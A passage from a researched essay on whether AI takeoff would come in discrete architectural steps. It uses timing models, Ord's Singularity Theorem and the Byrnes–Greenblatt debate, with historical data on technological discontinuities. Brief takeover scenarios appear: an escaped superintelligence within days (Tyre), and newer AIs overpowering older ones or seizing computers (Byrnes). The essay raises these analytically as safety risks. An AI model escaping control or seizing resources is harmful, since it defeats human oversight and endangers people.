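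Short gaps matter more for safety than long ones, because stepwise takeoff is supposed to leave usable time between steps. The average gap under this formula is four years, but half of all gaps are shorter than 2.8 years, and 12% are shorter than six months. The chance of another step also stays the same no matter how long ago the last one happened.

Random timing also makes long-range forecasts much less certain. The average decade contains 2.5 steps, but 8% of decades contain none and 11% contain five or more. With 19-fold steps, a decade with five of them ends with over two million times as much effective compute as a decade with none. Effective compute grows by 13.7 orders of magnitude in the decade with five steps and 7.3 in the decade with none, compared with about 10.5 in the smooth baseline. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, described discontinuous progress as a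 particular challenge for models of AI. One method it suggested was Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random runs and which Davidson later used.

Step sizes probably vary too. A distribution of sizes has a heavy tail if extremely large steps, though rare, are common enough to provide much of the total gain. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examine a convenient case, in which the logarithm of a step's size follows the same kind of random distribution as the gaps above. If the average logarithm is that of a 19-fold step, the chance that a step is larger than x is

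P(J > x) = x^(−0.34)

Half of the steps are then smaller than 7.6-fold, one in ten is larger than about 850-fold, and one in a hundred is larger than about 720,000-fold. Most steps would be smaller than those in the regular model, and a few would far exceed everything before them.

Steps differ less in size when measured in years of progress than in effective compute. At the baseline pace, the typical step is worth ten months of progress, the one-in-ten step 2.8 years and the one-in-a-hundred step 5.6 years. A distribution can have a heavy tail in effective compute and a fairly light one in years, so calling steps "heavy-tailed" means little without the unit. If the tail were also heavy in years, there would be a serious chance of a single step worth decades.

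If step sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, past steps are a poor guide to how large the next one could be. Ten steps would take about forty years at this rate, and there is still a 35% chance that none of them would reach the size that one step in ten reaches on average. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise warns that data on fundamental breakthroughs are too scarce for forecasters to extrapolate from past trends.

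### When AI speeds up the research

In the model so far, the gaps between steps depend on chance but not on how good AI has become. If AI does some of the research, a step may make the next one come sooner.

An early model of this feedback has an explicit setting for how suddenly it begins. In *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a 2020 post, Sammy Martin adapted an equation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Written out, it is roughly

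dI/dt = (c + s × f(I) × I) × I

where I is the intelligence of AI, c is the constant effort people put into improving it, and s is the strength of self-improvement. The function f(I) is the fraction of AI's intelligence that it can usefully apply to its own improvement. It rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve centred on the level of AGI, and a parameter d sets how steep the curve is. With a very large d, AI contributes nothing until it reaches AGI and everything immediately afterwards. With a small d, its contribution grows gradually.

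When Martin varied d and kept everything else fixed, gradual self-improvement produced AGI sooner, because AI had been helping all along. In one run he scaled the results so that the economy initially doubled every 23 years. With gradual self-improvement, output then doubled in nine years, then four, then about one, so takeoff was slow by Christiano's test. With a sudden switch, output went directly from two 23-year doublings to a one-year doubling. Martin called it an "irresponsible assumption" to apply the numbers to the real economy, since the model equates intelligence with output. The contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact figures, though.

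A large d changes how fast AI improves from then on but adds no jump in capability, and it happens only once, so it isn't a step in the sense used here. A series of steps requires a model in which progress comes in separate rounds.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord presents a stepwise model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He observes that equations like Martin's let every improvement feed back into research instantly, whereas in practice someone has to design, train and test the next system before it can help. He compares this delay to the one in audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps that each last about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are too short for people to notice, but in AI research they might last months or years.

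In his model, round n takes a time Tₙ, the generation time, and adds a gain ΔAₙ to AI's ability A. The delay between gains can keep ability finite. If ability starts at 2 and grows smoothly according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it becomes infinite after six months. If AI instead adds A² at the end of each one-year round, ability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in four years. It remains finite on every date because only finitely many rounds have finished and each has added a finite amount.

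Ord derives from this what he calls the Singularity Theorem. In his model, ability grows without limit in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- The gains add up without bound.

Doing far better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, and each round multiplies ability by 2 to the power of ability itself. The gains are enormous, but the total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite in finite time. If the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, then gains of just 1/n per round are enough for ability to become infinite in finite time. Real systems would hit some limit long before that, and Ord uses the theorem to show which kind of growth they might follow until then.

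One of Ord's rounds could be a change of architecture, but it could also be a cheaper training process, a better chip design or an improvement to the software around an existing model. Dozens of these smaller rounds could fit between two steps, where they would count as ordinary progress within one architecture. The theorem uses only the length of the waits and the size of the gains, so it also applies to a series of new architectures. But evidence that AI is shortening one of Ord's rounds, for example by reducing the time needed to train a model, isn't evidence that new architectures will come sooner.

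For an example of steps that do come sooner, suppose the first takes four years and each gap is half as long as the one before. The steps arrive after 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75 years, and the total for n steps is

4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

which never exceeds eight. Ord describes a similar example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on computers that they themselves made faster. Each doubling in computer speed would halve the time to the next one. If the first took two years, all of them would be over within four.

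For its first seven years, the halving series looks like a stepwise takeoff, and people have at least a year before each new architecture. But after the sixth step, all the others arrive within about six weeks, and after the tenth, within three days. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes jumps relative to the inputs that go into AI from jumps in calendar time. It predicts no large jumps of the first kind, but discusses Yudkowsky's argument that accelerating returns could amount to a jump of the second kind. In the halving series, no step is bigger than the first, but the later steps arrive so close together that they would look like one large jump in calendar time.

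If no gap between steps can be shorter than six months, the steps still come after 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 years, but then continue every half-year for as long as new designs remain to be found. With two 19-fold steps a year and 5.4-fold annual growth between them, effective compute rises about 1,900-fold a year. That equals about three years of baseline progress each year, but the growth rate no longer increases.

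| Gaps between steps | 3rd step arrives | 10th step arrives | Time for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always four years | 12 years | 40 years | No limit |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 10.8 years | 26 years | 40 years |
| 4, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 … years | 7.3 years | 11.7 years | No limit |
| Each half as long as the last | 7 years | Just under 8 years | 8 years |
| Halving, but never under six months | 7 years | 10.5 years | No limit |

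The theorem is a poor guide to the next decade or two. Gaps that shrink by 10% each time satisfy its first condition, but the infinitely many steps take forty years to complete. Two of the series that never reach infinitely many steps in finite time get to their tenth step in under twenty years. Ord cautions that growth can be dangerous without heading for infinity, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year.

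Ord thinks generation times are likely to have a minimum, because some parts of the research will always take time. The fastest loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself within seconds, improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of things to improve. He expects growth to accelerate while generation times fall, settle into a faster exponential when they reach their minimum, and level off as ability nears some ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that algorithms could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient between the full automation of AI research and the point where they reach their limits. That range allows four to twelve full 19-fold steps, or fewer if some of the gain comes between steps. If the gap between steps halved each time, improvements might therefore run out while the gaps were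 still weeks long.

Li and colleagues combine this kind of feedback with random arrival. In their model, the chance that an improvement arrives in the next day rises with AI's capability, so each step shortens the average wait for the next. If the average gap starts at four years and halves each time, the average total time is still eight years, but their formula gives a standard deviation of 4.6 years. Three quarters of the variance comes from the first gap. The uncertainty then shrinks only in proportion to the expected time remaining, which is four years, give or take 2.3, after the first step and two years, give or take about 1.2, after the second. Even for an observer who knew every parameter of the model, the standard deviation would be more than half the expected time remaining.

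They also ask how many gaps an observer must record to tell accelerating steps from steps at a constant average rate. For small changes in the rate, the number is approximately

n ≈ (12 × z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where ℓ is the logarithm of the factor by which each step raises the rate, and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error either way. If each gap is on average 10% shorter than the last, the observer needs about 14 gaps. Starting from four years, those take about 31 years. If each gap halves, the formula gives about four gaps, though it is only rough for changes this large. Four gaps take 7.5 years on average, which leaves six months before the end of the series. Even this is optimistic, because the test assumes that the observer knows the initial rate and how strong any acceleration would be, and can recognise every step when it happens.

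### From effective compute to ability

The model also assumes that steps do not affect chips or spending, although a successful new architecture might attract investment or reduce the demand for chips. Davidson's version includes money and computing power but not the supply of training data, and it ignores delays between building a system and using it. Li and colleagues show that such delays can matter even in theory, because growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if there is any fixed delay before an improvement can speed up research.

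Every step above is a multiple of effective compute, but nobody knows how to convert that reliably into what AI can do, and this is the model's largest omission. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in ability, and every 19-fold step adds the same amount. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, each step adds far more than the one before.

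Davidson's gap provides one way to convert the size of a step into a gain in capability. Suppose the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do rises evenly from 20% to 100% over his best guess of four orders of magnitude. A 19-fold step then adds 25 percentage points, and an 81-fold step adds 38. If the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the 19-fold step adds only 13 points. If the gap is one order of magnitude, the same step takes AI from 20% of the tasks to all of them, which is Davidson's whole takeoff in a single jump. He considers all of these gaps plausible, so the uncertainty about a step's effect is much greater than the differences between the rows of the first table.

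The choice of measure can also create or remove a step. A system that fails on one task in 1,000 instead of one in 100 works ten times longer between failures, but its success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9%. Ord points out that the average time between failures could become infinite while the success rate only reached 100%. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

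A multiple of effective compute can't accurately represent every change of architecture. Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, so better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let current designs master tasks whose answers can't be graded automatically. If he is right, an architecture that could learn such tasks might appear in this model as a small step or no step at all, yet change what AI can do more than a 19-fold gain in efficiency would.

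## Why would a new architecture cause a jump?

A new architecture causes a jump if it makes a large gain usable within weeks or months, much sooner than more chips, more spending and small refinements could have delivered it. The four main explanations of how this could happen all have serious critics. The new design might run on hardware that companies have already bought for the old one, or it might supply the one ability that existing systems lack. Its advantage might look small in tests but grow with the size of the training run. Or it might push AI past a threshold where many tasks become possible at once.

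### Hardware that is already in place

Suppose a new architecture does the same work with a hundredth of the computing power. In the baseline model, better chips and higher spending together multiply developers' computing power by 3.75 each year, so a hundredfold increase would take about three and a half years. With the new design, developers get the same effect from their next training run. They can use this gain to train a stronger model, or to run a hundred times as many copies of a model no better than the current one. If researchers find the design later, developers will already have more data centres to use it in.

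But companies already use those data centres to serve paying customers and run other experiments, so trying a new method at full scale means giving up some of that work. A company would probably do that for a hundredfold gain, but only after smaller tests had convinced it that the gain was real.

The new design may also run poorly on existing chips. Transformers spread partly because they fit parallel processors, and several readers of Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that those processors could efficiently run a network wired like a brain. Byrnes replied that researchers would solve this while the design was still a toy model, since some already try to make small brain-inspired models run well on ordinary chips. If he is too optimistic and a theoretical hundredfold gain is only tenfold on real hardware, the jump shrinks from about two years of baseline progress to one.

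### One missing ingredient

Yudkowsky guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer. The writer Eli Tyre argues that the difference between needing none and needing one is enormous.

If today's training methods only need more scale, each new model would be a little better than the last, progressing from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer and eventually a great researcher. This might take only months, but the improvement would be continuous.

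If one insight is missing, AI can keep improving in every other way without becoming a complete mind. Tyre's example is a way for an AI to keep learning after release and reorganise its concepts based on experience. Existing models know far more than any person, hold more in working memory and think faster. The first AI with the missing ability would have all these advantages from the start. Even a crude first version could therefore be the most capable mind on Earth, and Tyre thinks the world could go from useful but limited tools to an escaped superintelligence within hours or days.

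A toy example shows how this works. Suppose a research project needs knowledge, memory, speed and learning, and turns out only as well as the weakest of them allows:

performance = min(knowledge, memory, speed, learning)

Suppose an AI's performance equals the score of its weakest ability, and it scores 9 on knowledge, 8 on memory, 2 on learning and 9 on a fourth ability. Its performance is 2, and raising its knowledge to 10 changes nothing. A new architecture that raises learning from 2 to 7 also raises performance from 2 to 7. If it raised learning to 10, performance would rise only to 8, because memory would then be the weakest ability.

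One respondent to Tyre asked why learning should go straight from 2 to 7, since developers would more likely build a poor version first, get a small improvement from it, and then build a better one. The respondent cited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were arguably the largest public breakthrough of their time, yet they improved fairly continuously, and OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released one. The respondent gave about a 10% chance of a breakthrough within a single month that leads to very powerful AI from well below that level, and about a 40% chance of very powerful AI emerging soon after a change of method had made progress substantially faster.

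Tyre had partly anticipated this. He accepted that the first version might not be very good, but thought developers would be tempted to enlarge it immediately if it did something impressive. His argument also works best for an ingredient that developers can add to existing models. An architecture that replaces them would start with fewer advantages because it has to acquire its own knowledge.

### Gains that grow with scale

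Laboratories usually try new methods on small models because full-size training runs are expensive. Small tests are misleading if a method's advantage depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared small transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, the kind of language model that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most later refinements to the transformer brought small gains that were about the same at every size.

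This pattern appears if the error of each design, above some unavoidable minimum, falls as a power of computing power C. If the old design's error is aC^(−α) and the new one's is bC^(−β), the old design needs more computing power than the new one by a factor of

f(C) = k × C^(β/α − 1)

where C is the computing power that the new design uses and k is a constant. If α and β are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the advantage keeps growing.

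Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the transformer's efficiency advantage as about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17, so it slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in operations. A new method might be only 1.1 times as efficient as the existing one in a test at 10^18 operations. If its advantage grew at the same rate, it would be about 500 times as efficient at 10^26 operations, a scale that frontier developers now reach. An extrapolation over eight orders of magnitude is very unreliable, but a laboratory that discarded the method after the small test could be giving up a large gain. The size of a step therefore depends on the scale at which one measures it. This applies to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the transformer was worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

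Developers made a mistake of this kind when dividing computing power between larger models and more training data. They followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models, and researchers corrected it only in 2022. According to Forethought, the correction makes almost no difference at 10^20 operations but a difference of about tenfold or more at the frontier. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted so long partly because it hardly mattered until training runs became huge and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

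But an advantage that grows with scale can also produce steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would grow about 1.6-fold a year without any new discoveries. A jump happens only if the method remains undiscovered until computing power is already large.

Forethought thinks it would be hard for a good method to stay undiscovered for long. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. So the delay would probably end soon after researchers could afford tests at the scale where the method matters. Small tests can also make a method look more useful than it is at large scale. Filtering out poor training data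 helps small models, but one study that Forethought cites found that with enough computing power, not filtering at all works best.

### Thresholds in general ability

*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, a short LessWrong post, argues that the ability to generalise, meaning to apply what one has learned to new kinds of problems, improves in jumps. One new abstraction can help in many fields, and a better cognitive architecture helps in all of them. If takeoff begins when machines generalise well enough, a small further change in design could trigger it.

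A small gain in accuracy per step could let an AI finish many more long jobs. If a job has 500 steps and any error ruins it, an AI that gets 99% of steps right finishes fewer than 1% of jobs. At 99.9%, it finishes about 61%. Planning and noticing mistakes matter in law as well as engineering, so an architecture that improved them could make long jobs feasible in many fields at once.

The same arithmetic limits the effect. At 99% reliability per step, the AI already finished 61% of jobs with 50 steps, and at 99.9% it still fails more than 99% of jobs with 5,000 steps. Real work includes jobs of every length, so the share that AI can do rises less abruptly than its success at any one length. Usefulness may still rise sharply at the end, when the work becomes reliable enough to use unchecked. Until then, a person has to check everything, and the time spent checking limits the savings.

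The LessWrong post's other evidence is weaker. It cites "grokking", where a neural network first memorises its training examples and later seems to learn the general rule all at once. A commenter on *Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff* pointed out that the best-known chart of grokking has a logarithmic time axis, which makes a gradual change look sudden. The commenter also doubted that the human lead over chimpanzees shows a threshold in brain design. An animal's brain takes billions of learning steps for every step of evolution, but almost everything it learns is lost when it dies. Culture preserves some of what humans learn, which supports Hanson's explanation of the human lead.

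How much of the human range a step crosses also depends on how much ability extra effective compute adds. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast. He bases this partly on exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and says the error bars are huge. At that rate, a 19-fold step would take an AI from about 300,000th place in a profession of two million people to roughly 12,000th. AlphaGo Zero suggests a rate of two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase. At four, the same step would take that AI past the best person in the profession.

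### Byrnes's brain-like design

Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, makes a much more radical case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that language models will never become superintelligent, but that an architecture based on how the brain learns will. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models don't have.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any redesign of the cortex. People can also learn to operate a new kind of robot in a few hours. Byrnes expects one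 AI design to pick up new jobs in the same way, without a separate research project for each.

He also expects it to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train one from scratch. Training would take less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. This would be an extreme case of overhang, because the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these AIs.

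Byrnes accepts that getting the design to do anything impressive will take a lot of work. He expects getting from there to superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. He puts the calendar time at two years or less. At the low end, a single training run could take the design from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent.

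Byrnes gives two main reasons for such a short path:

- **No ceiling at human level.** Language models become capable quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks existing human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, did with board games. Reaching human level that way is hard, but an AI that manages it can continue with little extra work.
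- **Nothing to slow it down.** For takeoff to be smooth, some obstacle must keep the design short of superintelligence long after it has become impressive. Byrnes can't see what that would be. Developers could add neurons, speed the AI up, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

Byrnes thinks that AI will be easy to improve once researchers have the right design, so ordinary human effort is enough for this takeoff and AI doesn't need to improve itself. He uses a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Those who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think that the difficulty will rise steeply but that effort will rise even faster as AI joins in.

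An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable design. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but points to wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as simple ideas that people could have had years earlier. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He notes that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

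The evidence from the brain is also disputed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post, argues that people don't learn to drive from scratch in thirty hours, but adapt roughly two decades of earlier learning. If so, part of the brain's apparent advantage comes from experience rather than a better algorithm. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* said that several newer architectures match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck. Another replied that the bottleneck might belong to the whole approach, in which case only a more radical change would remove it.

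### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt accepts that a brain-like AI would have plenty of room to improve beyond human level, but in his comments on *Foom & Doom 1* he disputes that the improvement would be sudden.

Like Christiano, he expects a weaker version to come first, before researchers have worked out how to make the new architecture efficient. This version might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain and still beat existing AI at some tasks. A company with a very large data centre could still make it useful, so someone will probably be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Closing a thousandfold gap takes more than six years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and nearly four if it grows sixfold each year.

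Greenblatt also expects developers to mix new methods with old ones. They could attach an early version of a new method to a language model, or train it on vast amounts of human text even though brains don't learn that way. These mixtures would be useful sooner than the pure design, and developers have strong reasons to want early returns. Progress would then continue the existing trend, perhaps speeding it up, without a sudden jump.

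A simple core doesn't guarantee quick results, he adds. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet they took years to develop. Chess and Go programs also spent years within the human range. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. At the baseline rate, effective compute takes 1.4 to 2.4 years to grow that much.

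Another commenter noted that evolution works by small changes, so each part of the brain's algorithm should have been useful when it appeared. If there are twenty such parts, researchers might build a modest AGI with some of them and spend years finding the rest. Someone else replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may get nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it gradually.

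Greenblatt's probabilities, which date from 2025, leave more room for a jump than his arguments might suggest:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with fewer than 32 top data-centre chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI | 3% |
| A sudden jump worth at least two years of progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
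| The same, at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence | 20% |
| Language models turn out to be the key to AGI, if AGI arrives before 2035 | 65% |
| Scaling up language models is basically enough for superintelligence | 30% |

The first estimate assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. Greenblatt was least sure of the last two and called the 30% especially uncertain. He equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute, about 20 times the illustrative 19-fold step. His 20% therefore doesn't cover the smaller jumps that could make up a stepwise takeoff.

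Byrnes answered that weak early versions would exist but wouldn't matter. Because language models already do so much, he thinks a new design will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't, and by then it will be nearly finished. He added that mixing in imitation might make the new design worse. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she learns by asking what he means, and a habit of automatically repeating him would get in the way. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new design to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that this comparison implies language models would automate much human work first, and the new design would then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people, which is much closer to a stepwise takeoff than to Byrnes's scenario.

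In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes returned to the thousandfold gap and argued that most of the reported efficiency gains in language models don't come from a long series of better learning algorithms. He estimates that such improvements, apart from the transformer, have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. For example, the cost of training a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has fallen 600-fold, from about $43,000 to about $73. He tentatively attributes 6-fold of this to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 2.5-fold to tuning the software for particular machines, and only 5-fold to better learning algorithms.

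Byrnes concludes that researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start working on a method, so a brain-like AI wouldn't spend years a thousand times less efficient than the brain. But slow improvement can also mean that improvements are hard to find. If a new design started a thousand times less efficient than the brain and improved by only 30% a year, it would take about 26 years to catch up. Byrnes describes the history of language models as fairly weak evidence either way.

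### When would people see a jump?

Much of this dispute is about how long a gain takes to arrive. A hundredfold gain that arrives within a few weeks equals 1.9 years of baseline progress. If early versions have already delivered all but the last threefold, that last part equals about five months. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over four years is 3.2-fold a year, which is about the usual rate of algorithmic improvement. If it replaces that usual improvement rather than adding to it, nobody would see a jump.

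| Visible jump | Early versions | Hardware | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several years of progress** | Useless or secret until nearly complete | A large stock of chips that suit the new design | Removes the main weakness of existing AI |
| **Months of progress** | Useful, but the final version is clearly better | Chips need some adaptation, or the gain appears only in large runs | Improves many abilities moderately |
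| **None** | Useful early, and easy to mix with existing methods | Developers adapt and enlarge the system gradually | Another weakness soon limits it |

A jump equal to three years of baseline progress requires about a 1,400-fold gain, or an ability that the old design couldn't have reached with any amount of computing power. The middle row seems the most likely outcome for a successful new architecture, because companies have strong reasons to use early versions but can't always get the full gain from them.

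### Why would a step stop short?

Byrnes's scenario has one step, followed by a fast takeoff. Superintelligence may arrive up to two years after the first signs that his design matters, but for most of that time the new kind of AI would be less useful than a language model. Going from human level to superintelligence might take only weeks. He expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has released the new kind of AI, in a world that looks much like today's.

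For takeoff to be stepwise, something has to stop each step before it goes that far. The new design might have another weakness, as in the toy example where memory becomes the limit. It might use up the existing chips, so that further growth has to wait for new data centres. Or the method might have a ceiling, as Byrnes believes imitation does. None of these would stop the AI he describes, because it has every essential ability, runs on a few chips and doesn't rely on imitation. At least one of those assumptions has to be wrong for takeoff to happen in steps.

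Byrnes also doubts that several steps would be much safer than one. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that if the world had mediocre AGI for a couple of years, then genius-level AI, then superintelligence, at least one of these steps would let the newest AI overpower everything before it. He says the same of five steps. Older AIs might have taken the easy opportunities to make money or seize computers, but a much more capable AI would find ones they had missed.

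Whether a rival with older AI could compete after a jump depends on the size of the step. Greenblatt estimates that a 19-fold step adds about 1.5 standard deviations of ability, which is half the gap he assumes between the median employee of an AI company and its few best researchers. After a step of that size, a rival with many more copies of the older AI might still compete. A 400-fold step would cover the whole gap, and a few such steps would make the new systems far more capable than the older ones.

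## Has AI progress come in steps so far?

Since 2012, AI has made two clear jumps that followed a change of architecture in the broad sense used here. The first came from the transformer in 2017 and the second from reasoning models in 2024. Each equalled between a few months and two years of ordinary progress. Most other gains came from larger training runs and many small refinements. Some models' test scores also rose sharply in 2026, but little is public about how those models work, so a new design may or may not be the cause.

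### How often do technologies jump?

The broadest search for jumps, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, covers technology in general. It collects 21 case studies and examines 38 trends, such as the size of warships and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It calls an advance worth at least ten years of earlier progress a substantial discontinuity, and one worth at least a century a large discontinuity.

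*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Only ten events produced a large discontinuity that also departed clearly from the earlier trend. Another five produced equally clear jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of earlier progress. The most extreme example is the atomic bomb. Discover magazine reported that early nuclear weapons were worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives.

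Jumps tended to cluster in the same trends. Only 20 of the 38 trends had any substantial discontinuity, but those 20 averaged more than four each. AI Impacts counts at least seven in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic, two of which each equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. This looks like progress in steps, so there are precedents for a long series of jumps in one technology. But a famous invention doesn't always cause a jump in the measure people care about. Penicillin, for example, caused no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis.

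These counts don't give a rate for technology as a whole, because the researchers were looking for jumps and offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The ten-year threshold is also too high to detect the steps in a stepwise takeoff. At the baseline pace of 11.25-fold a year, ten years of AI progress would multiply effective compute by more than ten billion. A 19-fold step, worth about 14 months of progress, wouldn't be counted. The study is therefore more useful for judging how likely a classic FOOM is than a stepwise one.

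Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assumes no large jumps in general capability while computing power and research effort grow gradually. AI Impacts' results give this some support, since 18 of the 38 trends had no ten-year jump even though people had picked them as candidates. But the plan covers only foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network little by little to reduce its errors. It does not cover a paradigm shift away from such models, which is where one would expect the largest steps.

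### Where did the efficiency gains come from?

Older studies of algorithms mostly found steady improvement. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 study by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, usually through small improvements that added up fairly smoothly over the years. Hernandez and Brown found that in image recognition, the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an average of about 1.7-fold a year.

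The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives a similar impression. Contestants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, so the average innovation made training only about 14% faster. But they started with a transformer and worked at one small scale. The contest therefore shows how much people can refine an existing architecture, and methods that help only in large training runs would not show up in its results.

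Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different conclusion when they asked which changes had made language models more efficient. They started from an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older kind of language model, but the full combination achieved only 7.9-fold.

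They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and extended the trends to the computing power of 2023. On that basis they could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

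A single change of architecture therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as "punctuated", with long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

The exact share is uncertain. The researchers' largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they extrapolated over roughly five orders of magnitude of computing power. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's trend would change the 352 considerably, though the top two rows still provided most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. Few people have tried to find the best settings for very large LSTMs, so they may be better than they look. The researchers also didn't test improvements in training data. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times their total, and many small improvements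 could account for part of the difference. But they cite an analysis suggesting that the estimate may be about ten times too high.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the smaller scale of 2017's training runs. Other estimates for the same period range from 20-fold to 60-fold. The rest of the 352-fold advantage came later, as developers built bigger data centres. A 77-fold gain equals 1.8 years of progress at the baseline pace, and even that took time to spread, because Google's researchers had designed the transformer for translation.

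A smooth trend can conceal a step, and the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger "mixture of experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. These models become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

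Conversely, a sudden discovery can produce only gradual growth in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if developers have enough computing power to exploit it. Even a huge improvement in algorithms would then have a limited effect until developers built more data centres.

### Did reasoning models change the pace?

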